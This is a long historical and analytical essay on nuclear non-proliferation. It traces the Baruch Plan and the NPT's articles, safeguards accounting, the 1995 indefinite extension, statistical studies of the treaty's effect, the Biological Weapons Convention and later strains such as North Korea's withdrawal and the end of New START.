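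Better customs enforcement might have kept the machinery ban working longer, at least until foreigners had their own machine tools. Closer inspection would have caught some overweight cruisers but could not have saved the naval treaties, because Japan left them openly and legally. Scharre and Lamberth observe that some agreements succeed only until technology or politics changes. The naval treaties let any signatory respond to such a change by leaving at a set date, and Japan left at the first opportunity.

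## The nuclear bargain and its indefinite extension, 1968 to 1995

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), five states keep their nuclear weapons and every other member agrees never to acquire any. Most members thus accepted a limit of zero, whereas Japanese naval officers had resented a limit of 60% of the American fleet. When the treaty's first term ran out in 1995, the members agreed to make the treaty permanent.

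### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The first proposal for controlling the bomb was much more ambitious. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work worldwide, starting with the uranium mines. It would inspect countries for secret work, and no state could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The authority would have come close to Assadi's world government, but for this one technology only.

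The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with all states banning and destroying the weapons before setting up controls. Baruch's order would have required the Soviets to open their country and stop their research while the Americans still had bombs, and the Soviet order would have required the Americans to disarm with no way of checking what the Soviets were doing. Neither could assure the other that it would keep its word once the other had gone first. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviets, and the talks soon failed. Stalin was already building a bomb and would probably have refused inspectors whichever order was chosen. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949, followed by Britain in 1952 and France in 1960.

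In 1956, twelve countries met in Washington to draft a statute for a more modest institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would help countries use nuclear energy and check that they didn't use the help to make weapons. By then few in Washington expected to stop every other country's weapons programme. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, writing in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of nuclear history, quotes an adviser to President Eisenhower who said the American aim was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" such programmes.

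### Kennedy's forecast

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. He worried partly because a newcomer would not need to match the superpowers to be dangerous. After 10 or 15 tests, it might have a weapon two or three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

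Kennedy gave these numbers while talking about a test ban, five years before the NPT existed, though people often quote them as a measure of what the NPT prevented. He didn't list the countries or say how he reached the numbers, and he qualified them with "unless we are successful". They are good evidence of what American leaders feared, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened.

Kennedy got a partial test ban in August 1963. It left states free to test underground, and France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

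American policy also had conflicting aims. At the same news conference, Kennedy said he hoped to work out a nuclear force with America's European allies. His officials preferred a version in which crews from several countries would serve together on ships carrying nuclear missiles. The Soviet government saw this as a way of giving West Germany access to the bomb. The two superpowers could agree on a treaty only after the United States dropped the idea, and they presented identical drafts in August 1967.

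The UN General Assembly endorsed the finished text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to a note in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, according to a list of the votes published by the IAEA. France, India, Argentina and Brazil abstained. States began signing on 1 July, and the treaty came into force in March 1970.

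### What the parties agreed to

The treaty has only eleven articles, all reproduced in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

The central distinction in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is between nuclear-weapon states and all others. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Because the date is in the past, no other country can enter the category. A country that builds a bomb later can join the treaty only by giving it up, as South Africa did in 1991.

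Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and may not help a non-nuclear state to make them. Under Article II, non-nuclear states may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. Article I does not forbid one nuclear state from helping another design weapons. The United States maintained that it could keep its own bombs on allied soil as long as Americans controlled them. Delegates were still arguing about this in 1995, when they drafted eight versions of a paragraph on foreign deployments and agreed on none.

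Article III requires non-nuclear states to accept *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. The five nuclear states have no such duty. But all parties may not sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards will cover the material.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires parties that can help others develop it to do so. This is a real concession to non-nuclear states, but it also weakens the freeze. The same plants that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs, so a country can legally come quite close to building a weapon. Article V also allowed non-nuclear states to obtain peaceful nuclear explosions, for purposes such as digging canals, without paying for the research behind them, but no state has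 ever used this provision.

Article VI commits each party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. It has no deadline, no numerical targets and no provision for inspecting the nuclear states' weapons. A nuclear state can therefore build a thousand more warheads and say that it is still negotiating, while a non-nuclear state that hides 10 kilograms of plutonium has clearly broken the treaty.

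An amendment to the NPT needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's board at the time. Those same states must then ratify it, and it applies only to parties that have ratified. Dhanapala and Rydell (2005), in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, describe the procedure as seemingly impossible. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, was well placed to judge because he presided over the 1995 conference.

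The NPT's terms are very hard to change, but leaving the treaty is much easier. Under Article X, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but it needs nobody's approval. By comparison, Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the naval treaties.

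### How inspectors would detect a diversion

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear material and keeps records of every movement, and inspectors compare the records with what they can count and measure. For a plant that handles material in bulk, they calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

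With perfect measurements, any amount above zero would mean that material was missing, but real measurements have errors. A bomb also needs very little material. The IAEA's rough threshold for one weapon is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, and that its yearly balance has a standard error of 1% of that amount, or 8 kilograms. If inspectors will accept one false alarm every twenty years, they should raise the alarm only when the material unaccounted for (MUF) is above about 13 kilograms (1.645 × 8). A state that took 8 kilograms, enough for one bomb, would then set off the alarm only about 26% of the time. The chance of catching it would reach 95% only if it took about 26 kilograms, enough for three bombs.

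This is why inspectors also put seals on containers, leave cameras running and take their own samples. Most countries never run such a plant. Their reactors burn fuel in large, numbered assemblies, and a missing assembly is much easier to notice than a few missing kilograms of powder or liquid.

If the inspectors find a discrepancy, they first ask the state to explain it and may ask to see more. If the answers don't satisfy them, they report to the agency's director general, who passes the matter to its Board of Governors. The Board can call on the state to comply, and it reports non-compliance to the Security Council and General Assembly. It can also cut off technical help, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend the state's rights as a member.

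The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but its five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five nuclear-weapon states. A state that breaks the treaty therefore has less to fear if it is friendly with one of them. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto in these cases for this reason. The NPT itself sets no penalties. Dhanapala and Rydell also point out that it has no permanent secretariat or executive council to respond to problems between conferences.

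The system's other weakness in these decades was that inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. Iraq, a party to the treaty, ran a large secret nuclear weapons programme that came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Did the superpowers collude?

Scholars have usually described the treaty either as a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament, or as a cartel, through which the states with bombs kept everyone else from getting them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that neither account is complete without the other. In their game-theoretic model, the superpowers had to coerce some states into compliance, but enforcement was so demanding that they could do this only if most of the others complied voluntarily.

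Invented numbers can illustrate the logic. Suppose a world with few nuclear states is worth 40 units to each superpower, and stopping one country determined to have the bomb takes 10 units of aid, threats and strained friendships. Stopping 30 such countries would take 300 units, or 150 from each superpower if they shared the burden, far more than the result is worth to them. Stopping five would take only 50. That is still too much for one superpower alone, but if they shared it, each would give up 25 units for a result worth 40.

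The superpowers worked together only partly to share the burden. A superpower that threatened to abandon an ally over its nuclear programme risked driving that ally towards the other side. Washington could safely press its clients only if Moscow would not offer them protection or nuclear help, and Moscow needed the same assurance. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states.

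Some of the historical evidence comes from the negotiations, in which the United States and the Soviet Union settled the main terms between themselves, then used threats and rewards to get some of their own clients to sign. They also cooperated afterwards. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviets told the Americans, who confirmed it, and pressure from several governments made South Africa abandon the test. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to give up weapons work, and the Soviet Union did not try to win either of them over. Coe and Vaynman also use a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or failed to comply with it, and find that it supports their predictions.

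Coe and Vaynman also try to explain why the superpowers waited so long. According to the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald, they think a treaty was possible in the 1950s, but each superpower saw advantages at the time in letting certain clients have the bomb. France and China changed this. The Soviet Union had helped China's programme until 1959 and soon faced a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons. France, with its own bomb, became a much more difficult ally for the Americans.

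Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article in the same forum, finds this explanation of the timing too narrow. Nuti argues that the Soviets worried mostly about West Germany, and that the Americans changed course largely because Soviet missiles could now reach them. While the United States was fairly safe from attack, it could share nuclear weapons with its allies at little risk to itself. It shared them so freely that in 1960 a congressional committee found American control over some of those in Europe dangerously weak. Central control became far more important once a war in Europe could destroy American cities.

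Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said bluntly that the treaty was directed against West Germany. The diplomat thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, while a West German one could lead to a third world war. When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow refrained from criticising it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might help balance China.

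The Americans made exceptions too. After failing to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, they settled for persuading each of them not to test or announce what it had. In Pakistan's case, the Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan and Washington needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

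These exceptions are stronger evidence against the idea of a steady policy than against the idea of collusion. The superpowers did work together on the treaty and on several hard cases, whichever fear motivated them. But their enforcement depended on what else they wanted at the time, and either would tolerate a great deal from a country that was useful enough to it. James Cameron similarly argues that Cold War arms control as a whole helped the superpowers contain challenges to their joint dominance.

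### What the other states got out of it

The cartel account leaves out the benefit that most non-nuclear states cared about, which was that their neighbours would not have the bomb either. Many countries probably most wanted a region without nuclear weapons, but would want their own if a neighbour had them, because the worst outcome was to go without while the neighbour armed. Such a country makes no sacrifice by joining the NPT, provided that it can trust the inspections. The countries that needed coercing were those that wanted the bomb whatever their neighbours did, or that already faced a nuclear-armed enemy.

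The record offers some support for this. Ireland, which had no nuclear ambitions, began campaigning at the UN for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, well before the superpowers took it up. Latin American states signed their own treaty for a nuclear-free region in February 1967, while the NPT was still under negotiation. Argentina and Brazil, which had long suspected each other and had abstained in the 1968 General Assembly vote on the NPT, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, though neither had yet joined the treaty. The 95 votes in favor in the General Assembly are weaker evidence, since a client state may have voted as its patron wished.

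Coe and Vaynman would accept most of this, because willing members are half of their theory. The disagreement is about how much that willingness depended on policing. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations calls the regime a voluntary act of self-restriction that countries keep to because they feel safer with it, but adds that they feel safe largely because American power backs it. A small country could give up the bomb more easily if it believed that someone would stop its neighbor from getting one. The number of countries that stayed non-nuclear therefore doesn't show how many did so voluntarily.

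For decades, non-nuclear states asked the nuclear powers for a binding commitment not to attack them with nuclear weapons, and to help them if anyone else did. They did not get one, and in 1995 Britain and France were still refusing to put such a commitment in a treaty.

### India's objection

India had good reason to doubt that the treaty would make it safer. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and two years later China tested a bomb. Under the NPT, China would be a lawful nuclear power and India would promise never to become one. China did not join until 1992, so if India had joined at the start, it would have been bound for two decades by a treaty that its main rival had not joined.

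Indian diplomats also objected on principle. In 1965 the General Assembly had called for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. India argued that the final text lacked this balance because it put strict, verifiable duties on non-nuclear countries but only a vague duty to negotiate on nuclear powers. In its view, growing arsenals were as much a form of proliferation as new nuclear states, and a treaty that dealt only with new nuclear states would permanently divide countries by whether they had tested a weapon before a certain date.

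The weak point in this argument is that a freeze has to start with the weapons countries already have. No treaty in 1968 could have made the superpowers disarm, and waiting for them to do so would have let more countries arm, including some of India's neighbours. India was also protecting its own freedom to build a bomb. Its 1974 test, which it described as a peaceful explosion, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

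But India was right about what the text contained, and many governments that signed it had the same complaint. The objection was also partly about race and colonialism. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, a reviewer named Sarkar asks why the Chinese and Indian tests alarmed American policymakers so much more than the British and French tests or Israel's undeclared capability did. China was an enemy of the United States in 1964, which explains part of the difference, but India was not one in 1974.

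### A treaty with a date on it

The 1967 American and Soviet drafts of the treaty had no time limit. Italy and other allies did not want to give up a major weapon forever based on a promise about disarmament, so the final text contained a compromise. Twenty-five years after the treaty came into force, a conference would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The parties could not vote to end the treaty outright, but a single short extension would have ended it later.

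The treaty's parties also agreed to hold a review conference after the first five years and could call more at five-year intervals. Two of the four conferences held through 1990 ended without an agreed declaration. Non-nuclear states mostly used the conferences to demand a complete ban on nuclear tests, which they saw as the clearest sign that the nuclear powers meant to stop improving their weapons. The 1985 conference avoided failure only by recording the disagreement on this point in its final text.

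As 1995 approached, the United States, Russia, Britain and France campaigned in capitals around the world for an unconditional, indefinite extension. They also made some concessions. The United States stopped testing, backed negotiations on a full test ban, and dropped its demand for a right to leave that ban after ten years. Britain and France gave up their claim to test in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April 1995, six days before the conference opened, the Security Council passed a resolution on the security of non-nuclear states. Dhanapala and Rydell nevertheless describe a "lowest cost strategy". The nuclear states offered almost nothing new on export controls, technical aid for poorer countries or getting the remaining outsiders to join.

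The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May, with 175 of the 178 parties present. India, which was not a party, did not send an observer. A majority was 90 votes, and by early May Canada had 104 co-sponsors for a draft that simply extended the treaty indefinitely. Mexico also proposed an indefinite extension, but with a list of disarmament measures attached. Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states proposed successive 25-year periods, each starting automatically unless the parties voted otherwise. The non-aligned countries had met at Bandung in late April but failed to agree on a common position, partly because South Africa and Benin favoured an indefinite extension.

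The supporters of indefinite extension could therefore have won a vote. Dhanapala wanted to avoid one because he thought a public split over how long the treaty should last would make members doubt each other's commitment to it. The parties had not agreed on whether the ballot would be secret, and several governments that supported the extension wanted it to be. Dhanapala gathered 25 delegations for private talks and looked for a way to persuade the reluctant states to accept the extension without a vote.

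South Africa supplied the basic idea. On 19 April its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, supported an indefinite extension but proposed that the parties also adopt a set of principles for judging how well they were all keeping the treaty, and a stronger process for reviewing it. Dhanapala turned this into three linked decisions.

The first decision set up a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in most of the years between that could discuss substance as well as procedure. The second listed principles and objectives, including a complete test ban by the end of 1996, early talks on a ban on producing material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear states to reduce their weapons. The third extended the treaty. An early draft had the conference deciding this "by consensus", but some governments would say only that a majority agreed with the extension,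 not that they did. The final wording therefore noted only that a majority existed and that the treaty would continue indefinitely.

Only the third decision was legally binding. Dhanapala called the other two "politically binding". Rauf and Johnson describe the decisions as "interlinked but not conditional", so the extension would stand even if the nuclear states ignored everything else in the package.

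### The Middle East resolution

The package nearly failed over Israel, which had never joined the treaty and was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. In 1994 Egypt had told the United States that it would not support even a long extension unless Israel took a concrete step towards joining, which Israel did not do. On 9 May, when the three decisions were almost ready, 14 Arab states introduced a resolution that named Israel and called on it to join without delay.

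The United States would not accept a text that singled out Israel. Another version would have named all the countries in the region outside the treaty, which then included Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, but the parties couldn't agree on that either. Dhanapala delayed the decision for another 24 hours. The final text named no countries and called on all Middle Eastern states still outside the treaty to join. It also endorsed the goal of a zone in the region free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The Arab sponsors would not put their names to this weaker version, so the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored it instead. On 11 May the conference adopted the three decisions and then the resolution, all without a vote.

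According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Arab governments maintain that they agreed to the extension because of the resolution. Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* likewise judges that the conference could not have extended the treaty without a vote unless it dealt with the issue. Canada's draft had enough support to pass in a vote whatever the Arab states did, but the resolution gained their acquiescence, which mattered to the treaty's standing in the region where it was under most strain.

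### What happened to the leverage

Until 1995, non-nuclear states could hint that they would not renew the treaty, or would renew it only briefly, if the nuclear powers did too little to disarm. The threat was never very strong, because letting the treaty lapse would also have freed their own neighbours to build bombs, but it gave them some leverage. The nuclear powers made concessions on testing and security guarantees just when they were collecting votes for extension. The timing seems unlikely to have been a coincidence, although the end of the Cold War had made both concessions easier to offer.

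After 1995 no vote could end the treaty, whereas Indonesia's plan would have made the nuclear powers face another vote in 2020. The nuclear powers got the permanent restraint on others that they wanted, while their own duty under Article VI remained as vague as before. In exchange they accepted more frequent questioning and a written list of goals that other states could cite against them. Supporters called the deal "permanence with accountability".

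Only embarrassment and each state's right to withdraw backed up this accountability. Thomas Graham, one of the leading American negotiators, warned afterwards that failure to meet the new objectives, especially on reducing nuclear weapons, would endanger the treaty's permanent status. Dhanapala similarly warned that members might lose faith and leave. However, a state that left in protest would lose its neighbours' trust and attract the Security Council's attention, while the nuclear powers it meant to punish might hardly notice. Threatening to vote for a shorter extension had carried much less risk.

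China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May 1995, three days after the conference closed, and France resumed testing that September. Both later stopped, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in September 1996, within the deadline. No other objective in the package had a deadline, including the promises to reduce nuclear arsenals and to work for a weapons-free zone in the Middle East.

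## Whether the nuclear treaty worked, and what has worn it down since 1995

Nine states have nuclear weapons as of December 2026: the five that the NPT recognises; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined it; and North Korea, which joined and then left. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, points out in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that there were four nuclear powers in 1963, when Kennedy worried about a world of 15 to 25, and that five have been added since. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit for keeping the number this low, but it is hard to say how much. Since 1995, one member has left, the main nuclear exporters have made an exception for a country that never joined, and inspectors have lost track of enough Iranian uranium for up to ten bombs.

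### Who tried for the bomb, and who stopped

Most countries that considered building a bomb ended up without one. Counts vary with how much activity qualifies as a programme, but roughly thirty states seriously considered it, fewer than twenty made a sustained effort, and ten succeeded. Of those ten, only South Africa has given up its weapons, dismantling the six it had built. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996.

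| State | How the programme ended | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Dropped its plans during the 1960s | Signed in 1968, when it had largely decided |
| South Korea | Gave way to American pressure in the mid-1970s | Ratified in 1975, under the same pressure |
| Taiwan | Stopped under American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988 | Had ratified in 1970, and cheated |
| Argentina and Brazil | Ended their nuclear rivalry around 1990 | Joined in 1995 and 1998 |
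| South Africa | Dismantled its weapons around 1990 | Joined in 1991 |
| Iraq | Lost a war in 1991 | Had ratified in 1969, and cheated |
| Libya | Made a deal with the United States and Britain in 2003 | Had ratified in 1975, and cheated |

The treaty alone did not disarm any of these countries. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa changed their minds before they joined, while Taiwan, Iraq and Libya cheated after joining until others stopped them. But a treaty with inspectors should have most of its effect on countries that never begin a programme, and a list of abandoned programmes leaves those countries out.

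India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only members of the United Nations that have never joined the treaty. The UN counts 191 parties, still including North Korea.

### What Fuhrmann and Lupu found

Members of the treaty pursue nuclear weapons much less often than non-members. Sceptics such as the political scientist Richard Betts argue that the treaty is not the cause, because most states that join never wanted the bomb.

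The raw comparison between members and non-members could make the treaty look very effective even if it had no effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 countries out of 100 want the bomb, and that the treaty changes no country's behaviour. The other 80 all join, since they give up nothing they want, and so do five of the 20, which plan to cheat. Then five of the 85 members pursue the bomb, or about 6%, compared with all 15 non-members.

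The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected thirteen earlier statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address the sceptics' objection directly in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). A companion CSIS essay, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains their method.

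Their unit is the country-year, meaning one country in one year. They used a country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty. They then paired country-years that looked alike on this and other measures, except that one country had joined and the other had not. On the matched sample they ran a regression to estimate the chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year. If $x$ stands for everything they matched or controlled for, the estimate is

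$$P(\text{pursuit} \mid \text{member}, x) - P(\text{pursuit} \mid \text{non-member}, x) = 1.14\% - 6.65\% \approx -5.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

In the model, countries pursue nuclear weapons in about 67 of every 1,000 country-years outside the treaty and about 11 of every 1,000 similar ones inside it, a cut of more than four-fifths. In the same study, members were also less likely to succeed in getting a weapon.

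The difference measures the treaty's effect only if $x$ includes everything that affects both joining the treaty and pursuing the bomb. The most obvious omission is a government's secret intentions, since a government planning a bomb has every reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this and calculate that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. But the wish for a bomb could well be that strong, and a weaker hidden factor might shrink a sixfold difference to a twofold one without reversing it. The data are also thin. Few countries have ever pursued the bomb, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began, so recoding a handful of cases can change the findings of studies like this one. CSIS calls the study the best statistical answer so far to a question that statistics may never settle.

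The sceptics' argument also overlooks changes of government. CSIS describes a country that joins willingly but whose later leaders regret it and find that expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. Iran is at least a partial example. The Shah's government ratified the treaty in 1970, and the rulers who took over in the 1979 revolution inherited that commitment. Even if every government that signed was sincere, the treaty could still have restrained some of their successors.

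One study found that the non-proliferation regime discourages states from starting a programme but makes states that already have one less likely to give it up, according to an abstract published by the Rising Powers Initiative. This could again be a selection effect. If the regime has already put off the less committed states, those that carry on are the most determined.

### Alliances, sanctions and cost

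Cost is the weakest of the other explanations. Dozens of states have the money and scientists to build a bomb, and Pakistan and North Korea built theirs while they were poor. Cost must have mattered to governments that only half wanted the weapon, but it can't explain why Germany and Japan have none.

Alliances better explain why states don't build the bomb. In *Nuclear Politics* (2016), Debs and Monteiro argue that a state builds one if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably covers, and if it is strong enough, or well enough protected, that its enemies can't stop it first. Most states face no serious threat. The book opens with a Brazilian navy minister's remark that a bomb would be stupid because "We have no threats." West Germany, Japan and South Korea did face threats, but the United States had promised to protect them and could threaten to withdraw that protection if they sought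 a bomb.

But nearly all these allies also joined the treaty, so their restraint fits either explanation. Sweden is harder to explain by alliances. It was rich, technically able, formally neutral and close to the Soviet Union, and it still gave up its plans. (Swedish officers did privately expect American help in a war, so the case is not a clean one.)

The evidence on sanctions has a selection problem much like the treaty's. The political scientist Nicholas Miller has argued that sanctions against nuclear programmes look less effective than they are, because the countries with most to lose from American sanctions never start a programme and so never appear in the record. Under American law from the late 1970s, countries that bought the means to make bomb material risked losing aid. Pakistan went ahead anyway, but it is hard to count the governments that quietly decided against it.

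These explanations depend partly on the treaty. An ally or a sanctioning coalition needs to know who is cheating, and CSIS argues that inspections have often supplied that information or pressed a suspected country to open up. Brookings, another American think tank, published *Experts assess the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* for the treaty's fiftieth year. In it, the former official Robert Einhorn likewise treats the norm against proliferation, export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions as parts of one system. Fuhrmann and Lupu add that the treaty may give some people inside a country, such as the operators of power reactors who would lose foreign fuel, a reason to resist a weapons programme.

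Probably alliances and American pressure decided many of the hardest cases, and the treaty made the rest easier to police. That would still be a big contribution, because if Coe and Vaynman are right that the superpowers could coerce only a few countries, the policing depended on most other countries voluntarily forgoing nuclear weapons.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspectors

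The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, four years after the NPT, differs from it on the NPT's two most disputed points: it forbids the weapons to every party, great powers included, and it has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted a treaty that nobody could verify, but it gave up little by doing so because it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969.

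The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official text, expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to send inspectors, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had continued in violation of the treaty.

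Equal treatment did not make the Soviet Union comply. Without inspectors, other governments could not confirm or dismiss their suspicions, and some Soviet officials told themselves that the Americans must be cheating too.

Inspectors might not have stopped the programme. The Soviet Union, the biological treaty's worst violator, was exempt from inspection under the NPT, so NPT-style safeguards would not have covered it. Moscow was also refusing intrusive inspections in other arms talks in the early 1970s, so insisting on them in 1972 might have meant no treaty. Biology is also harder to audit than nuclear material. A vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant, and because microbes multiply, inspectors can't keep a running balance of them as they do for plutonium. Most parties seem to have kept the ban without inspections, probably because few of them wanted the weapons.

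Governments tried to add inspections in negotiations that ran from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It thought the inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. This is the problem of private information that Assadi takes from Fearon.

### How Iraq's deception changed the inspections

NPT inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site during the 1980s and found nothing wrong with what Iraq had declared, while much of the secret work was going on in other buildings on the same site. After the 1991 war, some experts concluded that Iraq had been less than a year from a nuclear test.

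The IAEA could change its inspections without amending the treaty, because the detailed rules are in separate agreements between the agency and each state. Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's board affirmed that inspectors had to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, which meant looking for undeclared plants and material. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. CSIS counted 133 countries that had concluded one.

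States can still decline the protocol, and inspectors are weakest in those that do. They largely missed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, which Israel bombed in 2007. CSIS nevertheless judged the system stronger than at any time in its history. Inspectors were also useful after a country had been caught. They oversaw the dismantling of Iraq's programme in the 1990s, and in the early 2000s a UN team reported no sign of active weapons programmes there, contradicting the American case for war.

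### North Korea's withdrawal in 2003

The first test of the tougher approach was North Korea, which had joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors compared its declaration with their own samples and concluded that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. When the agency asked in February 1993 to visit two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

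North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power stations. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

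The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when North Korea carried out its first nuclear test. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and nobody wanted a war with Seoul in range of North Korean artillery.

The inspectors had done their job, but the governments behind them could not agree on how to respond. North Korea had also collected technical knowledge and material as a treaty member before it left. As CSIS reads it, North Korea evidently thought it could race to a weapon more easily without inspectors watching, which is some evidence that the inspections were a real obstacle.

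### An exception for India

The main nuclear exporters responded to India's 1974 test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. From 1992 its members would sell reactors and fuel to a country outside the five nuclear powers only if it accepted inspections on *all* its nuclear plants. The 1995 conference endorsed the same condition in its list of principles. India could not meet this condition without giving up its weapons.

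In 2005 the United States, which wanted India as a partner against a rising China, proposed an exception. The group, then 45 countries, agreed in September 2008, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out. India promised to continue its pause in nuclear testing and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. The other eight reactors and its weapons plants were not opened to inspection.

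Supporters argued that India was never going to disarm, and that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting a few. They also pointed out that India, unlike Pakistan, had a good record of not passing its technology on. But access to nuclear trade was supposed to be the reward for giving up the bomb, and India now had both the trade and the bomb. Japan or Brazil might reasonably have asked what they had gained by joining the treaty. No member left over the deal, though, which suggests that nuclear trade was never the main reason most of them stayed. Pakistan asked for the same treatment. The group did not grant it, but China kept selling Pakistan reactors.

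The episode resembles the American decision to stop pressing Pakistan over its nuclear program after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In both cases, a leading enforcer of the freeze put another goal ahead of enforcing it.

### Disarmament and the end of New START

Argentina complained at the start that the NPT meant "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. For some time after the Cold War, the nuclear powers could fairly reply that they were cutting their own arsenals. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 at the start of 2025. American and Russian agreements, along with the scrapping of old weapons, account for most of the fall.

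The last of these agreements was New START, signed in 2010, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The two governments used its only permitted extension, of five years, in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in inspections and data exchanges in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) noted that this left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to observe the old limits for another year, but the United States did not take up the offer.

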